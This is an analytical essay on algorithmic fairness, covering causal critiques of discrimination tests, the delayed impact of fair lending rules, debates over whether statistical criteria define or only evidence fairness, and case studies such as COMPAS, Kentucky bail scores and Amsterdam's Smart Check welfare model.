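Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the social meaning of being a man or a woman includes the facts that more men apply to mathematics departments and that people associate mathematics with men. On their view, a researcher who asks how Berkeley would have treated women if they had chosen the same departments as men is asking about a world where sex means something else. They doubt that the answer can show whether Berkeley discriminated in the actual world.

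To explain why social meaning matters, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This may be irrational and unkind, but it isn't the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, because earlobes have no bearing on how society treats people. A graph that reduces sex to a bodily trait like earlobes leaves out what makes sex discrimination a special concern. They recommend diagrams of what constitutes a category, which could inform debate about when acting on that category is wrong.

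The objection is most damaging to attempts to divide the influence of sex into a direct path, treated as suspect, and an indirect path, treated as innocent. If the choice of department is part of what sex means socially, the distinction between the two paths has no clear moral significance.

Other tests don't require changing a person's race or sex. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that many experiments change only a signal of race. For example, researchers might send employers identical CVs under names associated with different races and compare the replies. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal of race depends partly on sociological and moral questions, and he holds that his analysis is compatible with the view that race is a social construct.

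Barocas and colleagues worry that this leaves the problem unsolved, because researchers still need to know what race is before they can say which names, accents or styles of dress signal it. Suppose employers reject applicants with a certain name because they associate it with poverty. Whether this is racial discrimination depends on whether that association is part of how society treats race, and researchers can't determine that from the replies to the CVs. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* accepts that empirical tests of discrimination are possible, but similarly argues that each depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

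The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An experiment with CVs can give good evidence that employers respond to names, and that is a serious finding even without a complete theory of race. Such an experiment is less useful in a case like *Griggs*, where the employer applied the same diploma requirement to everyone.

The three observational criteria largely avoid the objection about modularity. They compare people with different labels as they are, so nobody has to imagine the same person with another race or sex. But they treat A only as a label, so a 20-point gap in acceptance rates between two types of earlobe is the same violation of R ⊥ A as a 20-point gap between two races. An auditor's reasons for treating the racial gap as more serious come from what the auditor knows about race.

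The label may also differ from what caused the disparity. Ticking "male" on Berkeley's application form didn't cause anyone's interest in engineering. The original study attributed such interests to a long process of socialization, which the form doesn't record.

### When a fair decision leaves a group worse off

A criterion that favours a group today may harm it later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem using a model of lending in which an applicant's credit score determines the chance of repaying. Borrowers who repay gain points, those who default lose points, and the scores of rejected applicants stay the same. The paper measures the effect on a group by the change in its average score after one round of lending.

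In a simulation with American credit scores, repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan to someone who repays with probability p then changes that person's score by 75 × p − 150 × (1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank's cutoff is stricter, since it profits on average only when p is above 80%.

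In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable for the bank) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | −6 |

The group benefits if independence requires the bank to raise the group's acceptance rate from 20% to 40%, but if it requires 70%, the group ends up worse off than if the bank had made no loans.

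Liu and colleagues prove that independence and equal opportunity can each raise or lower a group's average score, depending on how scores are distributed. In their model, maximizing profit doesn't lower the average as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher score. In the simulation, when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, a bank satisfying independence lent so much to Black applicants that their average score fell. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent less and their average score didn't fall. Equal opportunity didn't lower the average in either case.

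They also found that fairness criteria help in more situations if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because the additional borrowers are then more likely to repay than the bank estimates.

The average score is an incomplete measure of how well borrowers' lives go, since a loan may also pay for a home or a degree. The result also depends on the assumed penalty for default. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 50 points instead of 150, lending to 70% of the group in the example would raise its average score by 20 points. The bank's table of groups, scores and outcomes would be the same in both cases, so no observational criterion could distinguish the harmful policy from the helpful one.

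Later studies, several of them cited in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), look beyond a single round of decisions. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang and colleagues let people's qualifications change in response to decisions over many rounds, and found that the same fairness constraint can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on how people respond. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* shows that a predictor can satisfy an observational criterion on its training data and violate it once deployed, because acting on the predictions changes the outcomes.

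*Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* treats the same feedback as an opportunity. If a lender's policy led enough people in group b to become able to repay that the groups' repayment rates were equal, separation and sufficiency would no longer conflict. To choose such a policy, the lender would need to know how people respond to being accepted or rejected.

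## Deciding what a test result supports

Suppose an auditor finds that a lender's decisions violate separation. The auditor could call the lender unfair, investigate further, or tell the lender to change its cutoffs. Which response makes sense depends on how separation relates to fairness.

### Four ways to use a criterion

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, the philosopher Will Fleisher points out that auditors use fairness criteria to evaluate systems, and infer that a system is unfair if it fails one. Developers use them to try to reduce bias, by training the most accurate model that satisfies a chosen criterion. Fleisher thinks that auditors thereby treat the criterion as a necessary condition for fairness, and developers treat it as a sufficient one. A criterion that was both would define fairness. He proposes that the criteria provide only evidence about whether a system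 is fair.

| The criterion is | If a system fails | If a system passes |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of fairness | It is unfair | It is fair |
| A necessary condition | It is unfair | It may still be unfair |
| A sufficient condition | It may still be fair | It is fair |
| Evidence | There is some reason to think it unfair | There is some reason to think it fair |

Many researchers have called the criteria definitions of fairness, and Narayanan counted 21 such definitions in 2018. If separation and sufficiency both literally defined fairness, no imperfect predictor could be fair to groups with different base rates.

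Others make weaker claims. ProPublica's conclusion about COMPAS makes sense if equal error rates are necessary for fairness. Hedden suggests that calibration may be necessary. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that different criteria are necessary in different situations, depending on what gives people a claim to a benefit. Beigang treats the criteria as sufficient for avoiding unfair discrimination.

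A developer can enforce a fairness criterion without believing that meeting it is enough to make a model fair. Hardt, Price and Srebro showed how to enforce equalized odds but denied that satisfying it proves fairness, and a bank might equalize acceptance rates only because it fears a lawsuit. The constraint therefore needs a separate justification, namely that people are better off, or more justly treated, with the constrained model than without it.

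### Counterexamples

Fleisher collects cases in which a fair system fails a criterion or an unfair one passes. In one of his own, a city wants to find houses with lead paint. Suppose the paint is in the houses of 400 of 1,000 Black homeowners and 100 of 1,000 White homeowners. Removing it costs little compared with the harm of poisoning a child, so the city gives every house the top score of 10 and removes the paint wherever it is found. A score of 10 then means a 40% chance of lead for Black homeowners and a 10% chance for White homeowners, so sufficiency fails even though nobody has reason to complain.

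A defender of calibration could answer that the city has stopped predicting. Its decision to treat every house seems fair, but Hedden's claim is about predictions. The example still shows that a violation of sufficiency by a policy's scores is not enough reason to reject the policy.

Fleisher cites Eva's example of the opposite error, in which a bank scores applicants by postcode alone. Within each postcode, Black and White applicants default at similar rates, so the score satisfies sufficiency. But the bank chose postcodes because it wants to turn away Black applicants, most of whom live in the poorer ones.

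Fleisher also argues against the view that a criterion can be necessary in a particular situation. He returns to Loi and colleagues' city, which gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school. In their view, the city must satisfy separation. Fleisher objects that it could fairly violate separation by giving extra help to Black children to redress historical wrongs, or by paying every child. The second example fails, because if every child is paid, the true and false positive rates are 100% in both groups and separation holds. The first is stronger, but Loi and colleagues could reply that need is then no longer the only thing that justifies a payment, so their principle no longer requires separation. Fleisher considers such replies ad hoc, but this one seems reasonable, since applying the principle already involves asking what justifies the payments.

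### How strong the evidence is

A failed fairness test can be evidence of unfairness without being conclusive, and later facts may remove the suspicion it raises. Similarly, a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon count against the suspect, even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's weapon can be stolen.

How strongly a failed fairness test suggests that a system is unfair depends on how often fair systems would fail the same test. Suppose an auditor thinks a risk tool is as likely to be unfair as fair, and expects 80% of unfair tools to have a large gap in false positive rates between groups. If only 10% of fair tools would have such a gap, finding one multiplies the odds of unfairness by eight, raising the probability from 50% to 89%. If base rates differ so much between groups that 60% of fair tools would also have such a gap, the probability rises only to 57%.

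Fleisher regards COMPAS's unequal false positive rates as strong evidence of unfairness, enough to outweigh the evidence from calibration. He is judging the whole criminal justice system, including the injustices that led to different rearrest rates. The gap is much weaker evidence about the tool alone, because an imperfect label with equal predictive values would produce most of it.

Passing a test can also be misleading. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so that the effects cancel and acceptance rates are equal. Ferrara proposes checking whether a second model can predict people's group from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If it can, the first model treats the groups differently even though their acceptance rates match.

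### When not to enforce equality

Even when a disparity in a statistic is good evidence of unfairness, that may not be a reason to equalize the statistic. A court could equalize false positive rates in the COMPAS data by giving a higher-risk label to more than 300 additional White defendants who were not rearrested. This would raise the White rate from 23.5% to match the Black rate of 44.8%, but every Black defendant would keep the same label. Fleisher calls this "news management" because the court changes the evidence without fixing whatever unfairness it indicated.

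Enforcing a criterion sometimes removes the problem. If faulty training data make a score overstate one group's risk, and the harm comes from people relying on that score, recalibrating it helps. The auditor needs to know what caused the gap before recommending a correction.

*Relative notions of fairness* suggests other responses to a disparity. An employer can predict a different outcome that serves its purpose equally well, or look for another model that is about as accurate but has a smaller disparity. Researchers have often found such models, including for high-stakes decisions.

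People may not even need to agree on whether a disparity is unfair before addressing it. *A broader view of discrimination*, another chapter of the same book, discusses a study of Uber by current and former employees in which women drivers earned 7% less per hour than men. The study attributed the gap to where people drove, how fast they drove and how experienced they were, and found no discrimination by customers or by the algorithm. The chapter argues that each of these causes could involve discrimination. For example, women might have less experience because harassment by riders makes them leave the platform sooner. Whether or not the gap reflects discrimination, Uber could make harassment easier to report, warn drivers who speed, and teach new drivers where to find work.

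### The book's verdict

Barocas and colleagues argue that statistical criteria have some moral content but cannot alone certify a system as fair. One reason they cannot is the framing trap, in which the criteria miss people such as those whom a bank discouraged from applying. *Relative notions of fairness* calls the criteria "one component of what it means for a sociotechnical system to be fair", to be combined with procedural protections. It holds, for example, that a decision maker needs a substantial moral reason to use scores that violate calibration. It nevertheless concludes that none of the criteria has a strong anchor in moral theory.

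Calling a criterion a component of fairness goes further than Fleisher, who treats it as evidence, because evidence of a wrong isn't part of the wrong. Which description fits depends on the case. When a phone fails to recognize Black owners ten times as often as White owners, the unequal error rates are themselves the unfair treatment. But if two lenders have identical records and only one rejected people because of their group, the records can at most be a sign of what that lender did.

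### Narayanan's category error

Narayanan has since become more sceptical, and describes writing the book as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), an essay published in a 2026 collection, he argues that the statistical properties of algorithms are only loosely related to what happens to people. In his view, fairness belongs to the whole decision-making system, including its staff, rules and social setting, so asking whether the algorithm by itself is fair is a category error. He also restates the book's view more strictly than the chapter does, saying that metrics are at best diagnostics and that nobody should treat them as constraints.

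When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although the scores were no more biased than the judges had been. Judges in mostly White rural counties responded to the scores by releasing more people, while judges in racially mixed urban counties changed their decisions less. Within the same county, releases of Black and White defendants rose by similar amounts. An auditor who looked only at the scores could not have predicted the statewide disparity.

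Narayanan's main example is hiring tools. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. Some tools score applicants on a recorded video interview, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists tested Retorio, which analyses videos, digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to the same video made its score much higher.

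A bias audit can miss that a tool is worthless, because a tool that picks applicants at random can pass all three tests. Suppose it picks 30% of applicants. It accepts 30% of men and 30% of women, so independence holds apart from sampling error. It also accepts 30% of the capable and 30% of the incapable applicants of each sex, so separation holds. Sufficiency holds too if men and women are equally likely to be capable. The tool would certainly do well in an audit that compares only selection rates, like the one New York City's Local Law 144 requires.

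Narayanan thinks such a tool does harm even if it treats every group alike, because it makes people perform for a machine in ways unrelated to the job. Employers mostly use these tools for low-paid work, such as retail and call centres, and seldom to hire the engineers who build them. This burden on poorer applicants doesn't show up in an audit of any single tool. He calls algorithmic fairness in this setting "a bandage for a bandage", because employers adopted the tools to avoid fixing a hiring process that already worked badly.

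He proposes instead that researchers study and design what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies. They would examine how an institution sets its goals and turns them into policies, and how its staff apply those policies to individuals. They would ask, for example, whether a welfare office should spend its money on better predictions or on helping more people, or whether caseworkers know when to overrule a score. This is more a research programme than a test. An auditor who has to report on a lender next month can use it as a list of further questions, but it gives no standard for judging the answers.

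### Complaints that involve no comparison

The encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Fairness* uses a distinction by the philosopher Joel Feinberg to explain part of what group metrics leave out. What a person is due sometimes depends on how others fare and sometimes doesn't. American constitutional law handles complaints that rest on a comparison with others mainly under the equal protection clause, and other complaints mainly under the due process clause. Some scholars use the word "fairness" only for comparisons and call the rest justice, but the name doesn't change how serious a complaint is.

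Narayanan asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. In ProPublica's data, about 1,150 Black and White defendants had a higher-risk label and no new arrest. With the same number of errors but equal false positive rates, the rate would have been about 35% in both groups. Each mislabeled defendant could still complain that the tool was too inaccurate for decisions about a person's freedom, and that they had no way to understand or challenge the score.

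Others object to detaining people for crimes they haven't committed, however accurate the prediction. They argue that a state that does this no longer treats people as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law. Narayanan doesn't take a side, but notes that the debate is much older than COMPAS and has received less attention than the error rates.

Research can inform such complaints without comparing groups. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose that high a risk. If they are right, the cutoff for detention should be higher than any risk the tools can establish,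 and a court that detains people based on the tools' scores wrongs defendants of every race.

The lack of an appeal process has also harmed people on a much larger scale. In the Netherlands, authorities used an algorithm to look for child care benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Narayanan classes this as a failure of procedural protection, because welfare systems of this kind often relied on flawed data and gave people no chance to appeal. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, so comparing groups could have revealed a problem. But equalizing the rates of false accusation would not have given the accused families a way to prove their innocence.

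### What group comparisons still reveal

Narayanan's own examples show that measuring disparities can lead to change. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening tool after finding it was biased against women. British police changed a risk tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Facebook changed its ad delivery system, though Narayanan also cites a later outside evaluation of that effort. He credits these successes to public scrutiny and the threat of lawsuits, and considers them rare. Still, critics needed evidence to show the public, and he acknowledges that bias is easier to measure in a central automated system than in the scattered decisions of many people.

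From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch national education agency used a simple set of rules to select students for checks. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that these rules contributed to indirect discrimination, and presents a method for finding such bias when the agency has no data on people's demographic groups.

Even the Kentucky finding came from comparing how release rates changed for Black and White defendants, first across the state and then within counties. The second comparison has the form of conditional statistical parity, with county as the chosen feature. The finding supports Narayanan's claim that testing the scores is not enough, but it also shows that the same kind of statistic is useful when researchers apply it to judges' decisions.

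In 2016, White residents in American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but thinks that only democratic debate can settle how much of the disparity Amazon must remove. He is right that no formula can settle this. But people could hardly have had that debate if journalists hadn't compared the neighbourhoods.

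### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair model and let outsiders examine the result. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the history of Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis.

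Caseworkers used to choose which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped a model called Smart Check would flag fewer people and find more of the applications with errors. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

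Here Y = 1 means an application warrants investigation, so a false positive is an applicant the model flags without good reason. City staff supplied the labels, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. The first model had the following results.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Independence |
| Flagged, among those who did not warrant it | 25.9% | 43.9% | Separation |
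| Did not warrant it, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Sufficiency |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | None of the three |

The city chose the measure in the last row, the false positive share, because it wanted every group to carry the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the measure in the third row because it thought that measure gave too much weight to efficiency. By the rejected measure, the model was less reliable for Dutch applicants, while the other three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants.

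The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that doesn't warrant investigation. The table implies that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants didn't warrant investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of applicants in each group, it would have satisfied the city's criterion but still flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't warrant investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. Amsterdam's measure is a reasonable way to compare burdens on groups, much like counting wrongful detentions per resident, but equalizing it doesn't give innocent people in each group the same protection.

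The first model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few institutions do. They had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among past cases that warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that did not warrant it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a need for investigation. In tests on the earlier applications, the gap in the false positive share almost disappeared.

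Other gaps grew. Among flagged applicants, the share wrongly flagged now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch people, and false positive rates differed more between full-time parents and other people. Lighthouse Reports describes the first of these trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. This overstates the impossibility results, because a more accurate model could shrink both gaps in that trade-off.

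Some objections were unrelated to these gaps. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that anyone could legitimately judge people by such predictions. He also warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect, for example, women with a migration background.

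In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at identifying which ones to investigate. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, which reversed the bias of the first model. The Dutch Algorithm Register's public *Researchworthiness* entry stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better at finding applications to investigate, but the pilot supported neither claim.

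Part of the explanation may be that more than half the training cases warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. A cutoff that suited the training data was therefore too low for ordinary applicants. A higher cutoff could have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 12.2% of 800 women and 10% of 800 men, also a relative difference of 22%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points.

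In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for consultants.

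The metrics were useful as evidence because they showed a bias in the first model and a different one in the pilot, before the city adopted the system permanently. They were less useful as a target, because equal false positive shares in old data didn't carry over to new applicants. The poor detection rate would have been a good reason to stop even if every group had fared the same, since investigations are intrusive and the model was supposed to reduce them.

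Smart Check's failed test didn't show that caseworkers were fairer. The city returned to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that going back was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
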